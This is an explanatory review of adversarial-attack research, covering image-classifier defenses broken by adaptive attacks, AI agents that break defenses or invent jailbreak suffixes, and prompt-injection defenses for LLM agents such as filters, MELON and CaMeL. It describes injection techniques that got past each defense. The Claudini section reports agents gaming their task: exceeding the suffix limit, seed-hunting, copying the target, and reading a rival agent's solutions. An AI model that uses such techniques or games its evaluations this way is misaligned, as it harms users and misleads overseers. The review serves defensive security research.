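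Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric explanation for the rest. A CIFAR-10 image is a list of 3,072 numbers, or a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. They collected images that a network assigns to one class with over 90% confidence and asked how many dimensions the collection fills. One of their measures is

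$$d = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2},$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the images along the $j$-th principal direction. If all the variance lies in one direction, $d$ is 1, and if it is spread evenly, $d$ equals the full number of dimensions. Real photographs of a class gave about 10. The images that an ordinary network confidently called "cat" gave about 3,060, and most of them looked like noise.

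A set that extends in nearly every direction passes close to every point, so a photograph of a dog would always have an image nearby that the network classifies as a cat. Salvatore and colleagues used a simplified model in which the set is an ellipsoid. They calculated that its expected squared distance from a random image falls from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid goes from few dimensions to all 3,072. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional classes were harder to fool, which is consistent with this explanation. Even in the most robust networks, the dimensions of the classes were far from those of natural images.

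The correlation doesn't establish the direction of causation. Salvatore and colleagues found their images by starting from random noise and climbing the gradient until the network was confident. If that climb is short, the images keep most of their noise and fill most of the space, so the high dimension count may partly measure the fragility it is meant to explain. A more direct test would be to train a network to have low-dimensional classes and then attack it.

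## Why did defenses tested against adaptive attacks still fail?

The adaptive attacks that defenders ran on their own methods were usually too weak. Some maximized the wrong quantity, and others stopped too early. Tramèr and colleagues showed this in 2020 by defeating thirteen defenses, almost all of which the defenders had tested with some kind of adaptive attack. They reported that the share of defenses tested this way had risen from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020.

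All thirteen defenses had passed peer review at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences. Tramèr and colleagues chose them for variety, taking only one when two shared the same idea or seemed likely to fail in the same way. Because the sample was not random, the result can't be used to estimate how often defenses fail in general. But they reported on every defense they initially selected, so they did not leave out any that withstood their attacks. They also contacted all the defenders. One group never replied, and the rest agreed that the attacks worked.

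Attackers needed new techniques such as BPDA and EOT in 2018, but in 2020 the known ones were enough. Tramèr and colleagues found that defenders often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defense without working out what kind of attack the new defense required. They suspected that attack papers were part of the cause, because these usually present only the final, successful attack and not the steps that led to it. Their own paper therefore describes the failed attempts too.

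### Attack the whole defense, as simply as possible

The attacks that worked were consistently simpler than the ones the defenders had tried. Tramèr and colleagues stayed as close as they could to plain gradient descent on one well-chosen loss, because it is easier to find out why a simple attack fails. They added complications only when the simple attack didn't work.

Tramèr and colleagues also included every part of a defense in the function they attacked. One defense compresses each image with a Fourier-type transform and rebuilds it before classifying. The defenders had used a static test, in which they made adversarial images for the classifier alone and showed that compression undid their effect. Tramèr and colleagues ran an existing attack through the compression and the classifier together. The attack needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels per image, compared with 15 on an undefended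 network.

A complicated defense is easier to attack once the attacker finds the part that determines its output. One classifier combined three networks and four separate scores for each class, with random sampling throughout. Only one score varied much between classes, and attacking that score alone reduced accuracy to below 5%.

The table shows four more of the thirteen, all tested on CIFAR-10 with a limit on the change to any single pixel value.

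| Defense | What it does | Permitted change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | What the new attack did differently |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble diversity | Trains several networks to differ in their wrong answers | 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% | Took more and larger steps, then added a second type of attack |
| Error-correcting codes | Combines many two-way classifiers | 0.031 | 57% | under 5% | Removed unstable arithmetic |
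| Max-Mahalanobis loss | Trains the network to map each class close to a fixed point | 0.031 | 24% | under 0.5% | Steered images straight toward another class's point |
| Mixup inference | Blends each image with random others | 0.031 | about 57% | 43.9% | Averaged the gradients over many blends at each step |

Breaking the ensemble diversity defense took little insight. The defenders had stopped their attack after 10 steps. Tripling the step size cut accuracy to 26%, and running 250 steps cut it to 10%. For Mixup inference, the defenders had averaged several finished attacks, each of which had failed by itself. The remaining accuracy of 43.9% is close to the 42.5% that the same network keeps without blending.

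The defense based on error-correcting codes masked its gradients because it used a chain of logarithms and exponentials that should have cancelled out but made the gradients numerically unstable. The defenders' own test results showed a problem. Accuracy was still nearly 40% when an attacker could change each pixel by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. A change that large can turn every picture into the same gray square, so a classifier with ten classes should do no better than chance. The defenders saw only that accuracy fell as the permitted change grew, and took this as evidence that they were not masking gradients.

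### When a higher loss doesn't mean a better attack

Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. With an inconsistent loss, an attacker can maximize the loss and still fail. This is a different problem from the one in the evaluations that failed in 2018, which often used a loss that was hard to maximize.

Suppose three networks vote on whether a photograph of a cat shows a cat or a dog. The attacker averages the three probabilities of "cat", calls the average $\bar p$, and maximizes $L = -\log \bar p$. Two altered images are within reach:

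| | Probability of "cat" from each network | $\bar p$ | Loss | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0.60, 0.60, 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.92 | cat, 2 to 1 |
| Image B | 0.45, 0.45, 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.51 | dog, 2 to 1 |

Image B fools the defense and image A doesn't, but A has the higher loss, so a perfect optimizer would return A and the defender would record a failed attack. The attacker could instead lower the middle of the three probabilities. The vote goes to "dog" exactly when that probability is below 0.5, so lowering it brings the attack closer to success.

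EMPIR, one of the thirteen defenses, takes a majority vote among three networks that store their numbers at different levels of precision. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that the averaged loss was inconsistent but tried it anyway because it was the simplest option. Accuracy fell to 1.5%. An attack with an inconsistent loss can therefore work, but if it fails, the failure is not evidence that the defense is sound.

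### k-Winners-Take-All

Most defenses with obfuscated gradients had them by accident, but Xiao and colleagues (2020) created them on purpose. Their activation function, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps the $k$ largest numbers in a layer and sets the others to zero. If a layer computes 3.00 and 2.99 and $k = 1$, the next layer receives (3.00, 0). A tiny change to the image can reverse the order, and the next layer then receives (0, 3.00). As the image changes, the loss stays roughly constant, jumps, and stays roughly constant again, so the gradient describes only the small flat region around the current image. Tramèr and colleagues saw such jumps when they changed the input by less than 0.1%.

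Xiao and colleagues reported that an ordinary network with this function kept 13.1% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, and that an adversarially trained one kept 50.0%. They ran gradient attacks for only 20 to 40 steps. They also tried adversarial images made on an independently trained copy of the network, which they considered the strongest black-box attack. According to Tramèr and colleagues, such transferred images usually succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely refute a claim of 50% accuracy.

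Running the standard attack for 400 steps made the loss jump around, and it seemed to find adversarial examples only by luck. The solution was to attack an average over the neighborhood of the image:

$$\bar L(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)}\big[L(f(x+\delta),\, y)\big]$$

Here $f$ is the network, $y$ the correct label and $\delta$ random noise with a standard deviation of 8/255. Averaging over a stretch much wider than the steps turns a staircase into a ramp, which has a useful slope. This resembles EOT, except that the attacker supplies the randomness. Tramèr and colleagues estimated the slope from 20,000 random points at each of the attack's 100 steps, a total of two million per image. Accuracy fell from 13.1% to 0% on the ordinary network and from 50.0% to 0.16% on the adversarially trained one.

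Adversarial training alone would have kept accuracy well above 40%, so the new activation function removed most of the training's benefit. This was probably because the attack used in training was too weak, as with thermometer encoding.

### A detector that tested images with noise

Roth and colleagues (2019), in a paper called *The Odds are Odd*, proposed to detect adversarial images by adding random noise to them. They assumed that a classifier's logits barely move when noise is added to an ordinary photograph but shift a lot for an adversarial one. If $y$ is the class the network predicts and $i$ is some other class, with logits $z_y$ and $z_i$, the detector computes

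$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[z_i(x+\delta) - z_y(x+\delta)\big]}_{\text{rival's average lead with noise}} + \underbrace{z_y(x) - z_i(x)}_{\text{predicted class's lead without noise}}$$

and rejects the image if the sum exceeds a threshold. In other words, it measures how much of the predicted class's lead disappears when noise is added. An ordinary photograph might have a lead of 5 that shrinks to 4.5, for a score of 0.5.

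Common attacks give high scores for two different reasons. An attack that maximizes the classifier's error produces extreme confidence. Noise might shrink the lead from 20 to 12, for a score of 8. An attack that looks for the smallest possible change stops just past the boundary between two classes. Noise might turn a lead of 0.1 into a lead of 4 for the rival class, for a score of 4.1.

Roth and colleagues tested an adaptive attack that used EOT to find images that stayed misclassified under noise, which lowers the first term. But the attack still maximized the classifier's error, so the second term remained abnormally large. They reported that the detector caught 71.4% of attacks.

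Tramèr and colleagues picked an ordinary photograph $x_t$ from another class and searched for an altered image $x'$ that minimizes

$$\|z(x') - z(x_t)\|_2^2,$$

where $z$ is the full list of logits. An image that matches the photograph's logits gets the photograph's class with a normal amount of confidence. This fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught 17% of the images when it used one source of noise and 10% when it used ten. They then averaged the same objective over the noise, and the detection rate fell to 0%, lower than the rate at which the detector rejects ordinary photographs.

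Attackers can also match activations deeper inside a network. On CIFAR-10, the classifier with four scores first extracts features with a standard pretrained network. Tramèr and colleagues matched those features to another image's, so the later stages received nearly the same input as they would from a genuine image. The attack evaded both the classifier and its detector every time. In adversarially trained networks, however, it is hard to move one image's logits to those of another class with a small change, so Tramèr and colleagues expected the attack on Roth's detector to fail there.

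*Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues, 2020) tested nine defenses against attackers who lack the model's weights, as most real attackers arguably do. The nine included k-Winners-Take-All, Roth's detector and two of the ensembles in the table. The adaptive attacker trains a substitute network on labels supplied by the defense, then uses that network to craft its attacks. Seven of the nine defenses improved on an undefended network by less than 25 percentage points.

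### Can adaptive attacks be automated?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have defeated all thirteen defenses. The same year, Croce and Hein released AutoAttack, a fixed program that runs four attacks. They ran it with the same settings on 49 networks that had no random component. For 48 of them, accuracy under attack was lower than the defenders had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight.

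Some of this success comes from human insight that Croce and Hein built into the program. With cross-entropy, the standard loss for attacks, very large logits make the gradient vanish, and Carlini and Wagner had to rescale them by hand to break defensive distillation. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* introduces a loss for which the scale makes no difference. As long as the network still classifies the image correctly, this loss is

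$$-\frac{a-b}{a-c},$$

where $a$ is the logit of the correct class and $b$ and $c$ are the next two in size. If they are 5, 0 and −5, the loss is −0.5. Multiply all three by 100 and it is still −0.5. The program also halves its own step size when progress stalls, and it includes an attack that uses no gradients.

The k-Winners-Take-All results allow a fairly direct comparison of AutoAttack with an attack designed by hand. On an adversarially trained network with a reported accuracy of 52.4%, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 18.5%. Its gradient-free attack caused most of the drop, and one of its gradient-based attacks didn't fool the network on a single image. The attack that Tramèr and colleagues designed by hand reduced accuracy to 0.16% on a similar network. So AutoAttack would have refuted the published claim, but a reader could still have believed that the defense gave some protection.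 Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defenses, not as a replacement for attacks designed by hand.

Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) challenged the claim more directly in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*. They observed that adaptive attacks consist of reusable parts, and wrote a program that searches over combinations of these parts for each new defense. They tested it on 24 defenses. On 10 of the networks, it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and on the others it did about as well or slightly better. The search covers only known ideas, so if a defense called for a new one, a person would still need to add it.

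### AI agents that attack published defenses

In principle, language models can read a defense's code and write an attack for it. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how often this works in *AutoAdvExBench*. They narrowed 612,495 papers to 211 sufficiently different image defenses with public code. They could not get most of that code to run after a few hours of effort, which left 51 implementations from 46 papers. They added 24 defenses from an online course whose code is deliberately easy to read. For each defense, an agent receives the code and 1,000 images, and must alter the images within the permitted limit so that accuracy drops below half its original level.

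General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defenses. Carlini and colleagues then built an agent that follows the steps a human attacker would take, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet got the furthest with it on the 51 research implementations:

| Step | Defenses that passed |
|---|---|
| Run the defense on an image | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Fool it with a single gradient step | 13 |
| Break it with an iterative attack | 11 |

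When a gradient existed but wasn't useful, the model never repaired it correctly. In one case, it replaced a step that had no derivative with an invented gradient that returned the sum of the pixels. BPDA, published seven years earlier, solves this kind of problem.

The models had trouble working with research code, as well as lacking insight. Some of the defenses had already been broken in published work, but giving the model the attack paper barely improved its success rate. None of the models broke any of the 16 defenses written for an early version of the TensorFlow library, because they kept calling functions that the old version doesn't have. On the course defenses, which use the same ideas in clean code, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 13% on research code.

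Scores rose within a few months. In the final version of the benchmark paper, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the research implementations and that an ensemble of agents broke 37%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures probably understate what agents can do now. But a success on the benchmark is weaker evidence against a defense than a published break, because Carlini and colleagues simplified some of the defenses or ran them with settings that may not have been the best.

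### AI agents that design attacks

In *Claudini* (2026), Panfilov, Romov and colleagues had agents invent general attack algorithms for language models. They gave each agent the code and results of 33 existing methods, most of them relatives of GCG. The agent wrote a new method, tested it with a fixed amount of compute, studied the result and tried again, about 100 times per run. Its goal was to find a suffix $x$ that minimizes

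$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{T} \log p(t_i \mid x,\, t_{<i}),$$

which is small when the model is likely to answer with a chosen text made of the tokens $t_1, \dots, t_T$.

One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that labels messages as safe or unsafe. The researchers used each method to optimize a suffix on a single harmful request, then tested that suffix on 40 others. The best existing method got the model to label 47.5% of them safe. Claude Opus 4.6 designed methods that reached 75% in one run and 80% in another. The older methods had overfitted, doing better than Claude's on the first request but worse on new ones.

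The agents' methods also worked on a model that wasn't used to develop them. Against Meta-SecAlign-70B, which was trained to resist prompt injection, the best existing method succeeded 82% of the time after automatic tuning. A method that Claude had developed on three smaller models, using random target tokens, succeeded 100% of the time.

Most of this progress came from recombining and tuning human ideas. Opus 4.6's best loss on one of the smaller models was 0.12 when it started with the whole library, but 2.12 when it started with GCG alone, even though it could search the internet. The new ideas were mainly ways to escape when the search got stuck. Panfilov and colleagues saw no fundamentally new algorithm, but thought their setup might be the reason, since agents could test only complete attacks and couldn't explore partial ideas as a human researcher would.

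The agents also needed supervision. After running out of real improvements, Claude began lengthening the suffix beyond the limit and searching for lucky random seeds, which lowered its training loss but did not help on new requests. GPT-5.5 found that it could copy the target text into its starting suffix, and the researchers had to forbid this. In another run, it looked up a competing agent's solutions on the same computers and tried to build on them, so the researchers stopped the run and restarted it from an earlier point.

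Panfilov and colleagues argue that any new defense should at least have to survive attacks of this kind. This requirement would catch failures like the one in ensemble diversity, where the defenders hadn't run a known attack for long enough. It may not have caught the failure of Roth's noise detector, because the crucial step there was replacing the objective, and in *Claudini* people chose both the loss and the target text.

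Defenders are starting to use automated attacks in their own evaluations. *APEX* (2026), which proposes a defense for AI agents, used GPT-5.4 to optimize a separate attack against each defense in its comparison. *AutoDojo* (2026), a reusable benchmark for prompt injection, takes a similar approach. PIGuard, a filter trained to spot injected instructions, blocked every static attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of AutoDojo's adaptive attacks succeeded. Some defenses withstood these attacks, particularly those that protect the system around the model.

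Language models still have no counterpart to AutoAttack, according to *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026), partly because such a program would have to work on any combination of models and filters using only their outputs. Automated tests can also miss whole categories of attack. *AutoPI* (2026) points out that an evaluation that leaves out one technique for writing injections can overstate robustness, however well it adapts the techniques it includes.

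## How did language-model defenses fare against attackers who adapt?

Most language-model defenses failed against attackers who adapted. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defenses and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. All 12 try to make a model resist malicious text or to detect such text. Designs that instead limit what the text can cause have held up better so far, but agents that use them cost more to run and complete fewer tasks.

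Some of the 12 defenses target jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker. Others target prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page, to divert the model from its user's task. Prompt injection is most dangerous for agents, which are language models that use tools to send messages, move money or edit files.

### Why gradients help less with text

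The gradient attack GCG represents each token as a vector $e$ with a 1 in that token's position and 0 everywhere else. If an attacker replaces token $a$ with token $b$, the gradient predicts that the loss $L$ will change by

$$(e_b - e_a)\cdot \nabla_e L.$$

GCG uses these predictions to choose promising swaps, tries a batch of them on the model and keeps the best. The predictions are often poor because a swap is never a tiny change.

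Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, tested how much the gradient contributes to GCG by making it choose swaps at random instead. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, random choices succeeded about 33% of the time and gradient-guided ones about 25%. The researchers also compared GCG with TAP, which needs no gradients. In TAP, one language model writes several versions of an injection, another scores the target's responses, and the best versions go on to the next round. When each method had to find a single injection that worked across many tasks, TAP succeeded 45.2% of the time and GCG 24.1%. A TAP run took 2.4 hours and a GCG run almost 22. GCG might do better with more computing power, but its injections also transferred poorly, succeeding less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

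Developers of language-model defenses had no attack comparable to PGD that was dependable and took little compute. According to Nasr and colleagues, these developers either reused a fixed set of prompts from earlier papers or briefly ran a general-purpose optimizer without adapting it to the defense. Fixed sets are convenient, but their prompts were ones that worked on older models. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) think many newer models were probably trained on the most widely used attack templates.

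### One loop, four kinds of attacker

All the attacks of Nasr and colleagues follow the same loop. The attacker proposes candidate texts, scores them by trying them on the defended system, selects the best, and updates the search before proposing more. They ran this loop in four ways:

- **Gradient.** They used GCG on only one defense, because they consider gradient attacks on text unreliable.
- **Reinforcement learning.** An attacker model writes a text, receives the target's response and a score, and tries again, for five rounds. Training then adjusts the attacker's weights to favor what scored well across many such sessions.
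- **Search.** The program keeps a pool of past attempts and has Gemini 2.5 Pro write new variations on some of them. A critic model grades each result from 1 to 10, because a plain yes or no would give the search nothing to improve on before its first success.
- **Human.** More than 500 people entered a competition with $20,000 in prizes. They typed injections into a web page and watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it responded.

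Nasr and colleagues picked the attacks that seemed most likely to beat each defense. They checked the successes by hand, since attacks can also fool automated judges.

They tested eight of the defenses on AgentDojo, a simulated environment in which an agent handles ordinary requests while some of the emails, files or web pages it reads contain injections. A program then checks whether the agent carried out the attacker's action, such as sending a certain email. AgentDojo comes with a static attack, a fixed template that presents the injection as an important message. The table shows attack success rates for seven of the eight defenses on two underlying models, and the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed without an attack.

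| Defense | Static attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI Detector | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
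| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The static attack never succeeded on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defense, so a defense that did nothing would have gotten a perfect score in a static test on that model. The search attack succeeded 75% of the time on the same undefended model.

GPT-5 Mini was still harder to attack than Gemini. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would close the gap, but they didn't test this. Hofer and colleagues found the larger GPT-5 even more resistant. Their best attack succeeded in about 5% of trials, though it worked at least once on 30% of the task combinations over repeated runs.

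Nasr and colleagues warn against using their numbers to rank the 12 defenses. They followed each defense's original evaluation where they could, so the benchmarks and goals differ across defenses.

### Instructions in the prompt

The simplest defenses add text to the prompt. Spotlighting puts untrusted material between special markers and tells the model not to follow instructions there. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material so the model doesn't lose track of the request. Both are based on the assumption that injections work by distracting the model from its real task.

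Static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defenses, while the search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. One successful injection presented the attacker's action as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the user's request doesn't help against this, because an agent trying to finish the user's task has a reason to complete the supposed first step.

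The 1% figure is also due more to the model than to the defense. It matches the result for Spotlighting on a model already trained to resist injections, where the static attack succeeded only 5% of the time without Spotlighting. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting lowered the static attack's success rate only from 30% to 28%.

RPO, a third prompting defense, is aimed at jailbreaks. Its developers used an optimizer to find text that makes the model refuse harmful requests, and tuned that text against known attacks. Reinforcement learning defeated it 98% of the time, and GCG did so 96% of the time. Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with and without these prompting defenses.

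### Training on known attacks

Three of the defenses train the model on examples of attacks, in the hope that it will learn to resist new ones. StruQ separates the user's request from the data and trains the model to respond only to the request. The reinforcement-learning attacker made it output a chosen phrase in every case tested, usually by imitating the system-level instructions that developers give a model. MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to ignore instructions in data, went from 2% on the static attack to 96% under search. (Circuit Breakers, which trains on a model's internal activations, also fell.)

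Thermometer encoding had a similar weakness in 2018 because its developers trained the network against a weak attack. MetaSecAlign's training slowed the search, which needed a median of 37 queries to find its first working injection, compared with 14 on ordinary Llama 3.3 70B. The extra queries are a small obstacle for an attacker who can automate them.

### Filters

Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are separate detectors that screen what a model reads or writes. At least the first three are small language models trained on examples of harmless text and known attacks. The attacker received the detector's verdict and confidence score after each attempt. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model, the search succeeded 71% of the time against PIGuard and at least 90% of the time against the other three.

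PIGuard did better, but agents protected by it completed only 39% of ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without a filter. Protect AI Detector lowered task completion by the same amount and gave less protection.

Filters look for text that resembles an instruction, but an injection doesn't have to resemble one. *AutoDojo* gives an example in which a user asks an agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and the attacker controls part of that file. The static injection orders the agent to make a transfer, and PIGuard deletes most of it. The adaptive version uses the same trick as invoice fraud against people. It looks like a normal invoice, with payment details and a notice that the payee's account has changed. PIGuard lets it through, and the agent pays the attacker.

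This weakness is greatest when users let the material the agent reads determine what it does, as when they ask it to do everything on a to-do list. On such tasks, *AutoDojo* attacks got past PIGuard 54.2% of the time on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, compared with 17.3% when the request specified the action and all its details. The first figure comes from only 24 test cases, but the other two filters that had stopped most static attacks showed the same pattern.

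Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful as one layer of protection, because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks.

### Hidden checks

The last two defenses rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel asks a language model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text. If the model fails, the text has probably taken control of it, so the defense flags the text as unsafe. The reinforcement-learning attacker learned to redefine the user's task instead of openly replacing it. In one case, it turned a request to judge the mood of a message into a spam check by presenting mood as a clue to whether the message was spam. The model performed the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as an undefended model, and Data Sentinel did not detect the attack.

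MELON runs the agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a harmless one, such as summarizing the material the agent read. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from the material and not from the user, so MELON blocks it. The defense depends on an injection acting the same way in both runs.

On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time even when the attacker didn't know how MELON worked, because some injections happened to take effect only in the real run. When the attacker knew the design, success rose to 95%. The search then produced injections that included an instruction to ignore them if the agent's task was to summarize. The attacker needed to know only what kind of request the hidden one was, not its exact wording.

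### People against automated search

Nasr and colleagues compared human contestants with the search attack on 29 combinations of task, defense and model that both had attempted. The search succeeded on 69% of them within 800 queries, while each of the 29 was beaten by at least one contestant.

The comparison favors the humans because it counts a success by any contestant, of whom there could be hundreds, while the search ran once per scenario with no restarts. Three contestants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, slightly more than the search, which did better than the other two. The much larger advantage of the contestants as a group came from their number and variety. The search also tended to stop improving after 100 to 200 queries, and Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy among its attacks. They recommend that researchers try to break their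 own defenses by hand and make it easy for others to do the same.

### First attempts and later ones

Even without a special defense, a model can look much safer on an attacker's first attempt than on later ones. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attack one another in 21 scenarios, such as extracting a password or getting a weak paper accepted. The attacker could try up to 15 times and remembered earlier responses, while the defending model had no memory of earlier attempts.

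| Defending model | Success on the first attempt | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

Jain and colleagues ran a control on three scenarios to test whether more attempts alone explained the increase. They compared an attacker that had a memory of its earlier attempts with one that did not, and gave both 15 tries. The first won 13 of 36 contests and the second won none, so the first was learning from the responses. The gap may be smaller on other tasks, because they had revised their scenarios so that successful attacks could emerge over several rounds.

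They also saved the inputs from successful attacks and replayed them. The inputs worked again 67.2% of the time on the same model, but only 11.8% of the time on a different model. A fixed set of old attacks can therefore miss weaknesses that an attacker would find by attacking the new model directly.

The experiment's results were slightly more favorable to prompting defenses than those of the twelve-defense study. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph telling the defending model to trust its original task over later additions that contradict it. Across six scenarios, the attack success rate fell from 40.7% to 25.9%. The paragraph stopped every attack that relied on forged authority in two of the scenarios, but it did not change how often models revealed a password.

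Persistence pays off against commercial agents too. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, where adaptive prompt injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, a hundred attempts would succeed with probability

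$$1 - 0.953^{100} \approx 0.99.$$

The lower measured figure suggests that some of the tested situations were much harder to attack than others.

### Limiting what injected text can do

Databases once had a similar problem. Attackers typed commands into web forms, and programs that pasted the text into a database query ran them. Narisetty and colleagues point out that programmers solved this by fixing the query's structure before inserting the user's text, rather than by getting better at detecting malicious text. The database could then treat the user's text only as data. Language models have no such separation between instructions and data, because both reach them as one stream of tokens. Several research groups have therefore tried to build the separation around the model.

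The best-known design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It builds on an earlier idea from the programmer Simon Willison and uses two language models. The privileged model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The quarantined model extracts information from untrusted material but can't use tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.

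Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the rent stated in the landlord's latest email. The program might look like this:

```
email   = latest_email(sender="landlord")
amount  = quarantined_model("How much is due?", email)
account = quarantined_model("Which account should receive it?", email)
send_money(to=account, amount=amount)
```

A hidden instruction in the email to forward the user's inbox to a stranger has no effect, because the program has no step that forwards anything. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call this control flow integrity in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. The privileged model determines which actions can occur, in what order and under what conditions, without ever receiving the untrusted text.

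The email can still influence the values that the program uses. For instance, it could cause the quarantined model to return the attacker's account number. CaMeL's interpreter therefore tags each value with its source and who may read it, and checks these tags against a security policy before every tool call (*CaMeLoT*, 2026). If the policy required a payment's account number to come from the user, the interpreter would stop a payment to the attacker's account or ask the user to approve it.

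This protection depends on someone writing good policies and on users reading approval requests carefully. CaMeL also doesn't try to prevent injections that only affect text, such as a document that makes the agent produce a misleading summary. Debenedetti and colleagues themselves demonstrated ways to leak information indirectly. For example, if a private value determines whether a program stops with an error, an outsider who can see which later steps ran may be able to infer something about that value.

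### What CaMeL costs

On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no injection within its threat model succeeded. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, with GPT-4o, CaMeL needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens for the median task. In *AutoDojo*'s tests, CaMeL was the most effective of ten defenses overall, but it also caused the largest drop in completed tasks on four of five models.

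AgentDojo suits CaMeL because an agent can plan nearly all of its tasks in advance. Li and colleagues found that only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan partway through. They built 60 tasks that all require such a change, for example because a shop's website asks the agent to log in first. CaMeL completed none of them with any model tested, while an undefended agent running GPT-4o completed 53%. CaMeL's attack success rate was also 0%, but this isn't evidence of security because the agent completed no tasks.

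Foerster and colleagues, whose team includes two of CaMeL's designers, had more success in an even less predictable setting, in which agents operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Their privileged model writes a program with branches for many possible events, such as a cookie notice appearing or a click failing. These programs averaged 41.1 tool calls, compared with 4.9 on AgentDojo. On 60 tasks that the undefended agent could do, better planning instructions raised success within three attempts from 18% to 58%. The total failure that Li and colleagues observed may therefore come partly from how CaMeL's planner was instructed, though nobody has tested this on their tasks.

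The protected agent still lost much of its ability. Of the 109 tasks that an undefended Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent had completed, the protected version completed 57% when it could try five plans and 28% when it could try only one. Stronger planning models did better, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that the loss will shrink as models improve at writing code and planning.

### Attacks on a fixed plan

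Branches also make possible a new attack, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. In their example, a web advertisement imitates a cookie notice. The program already contains a step for dismissing such notices, so the quarantined model finds the fake one and the agent clicks it, which opens the attacker's website. The attacker misleads the agent about when to take an action the plan already allows, without adding a new one. Foerster and colleagues left out CaMeL's policies here because it is hard to write a policy that separates harmless clicks from harmful ones. They tried checking the page's code and having a second model confirm what was on the screen, but attacks got past both checks.

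There is less evidence about how well these designs resist attackers who target them specifically. Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL out of their study because in most of the scenarios the agent plans before it reads the injection, so their attack was bound to fail there. They added that such designs work for a limited range of tasks. *Learning to Inject* (2026), which trains a model to write injections, excludes CaMeL for much the same reason. *AutoDojo* includes it, but its attacker isn't told which defense it faces and gets feedback only on whether each injection worked.

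Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a company that builds security tools of this kind, argue that the field has again relied too heavily on static tests. They ran an adaptive attack on Progent, which leaves the agent unchanged and checks each tool call against a list of permitted actions. A language model writes and updates that list, so they designed injections to get the model to permit the attacker's action. On a small open model, Progent had reduced the static attack's success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adaptive attack succeeded even less often, at 2.6%. That may be because disguising the attacker's request as routine also made the agent less likely to carry it out. Narisetty and colleagues didn't try stronger optimization, or an attack that reaches its goal using only actions that Progent already permits.

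## What does removing the refusal direction show about safety training?

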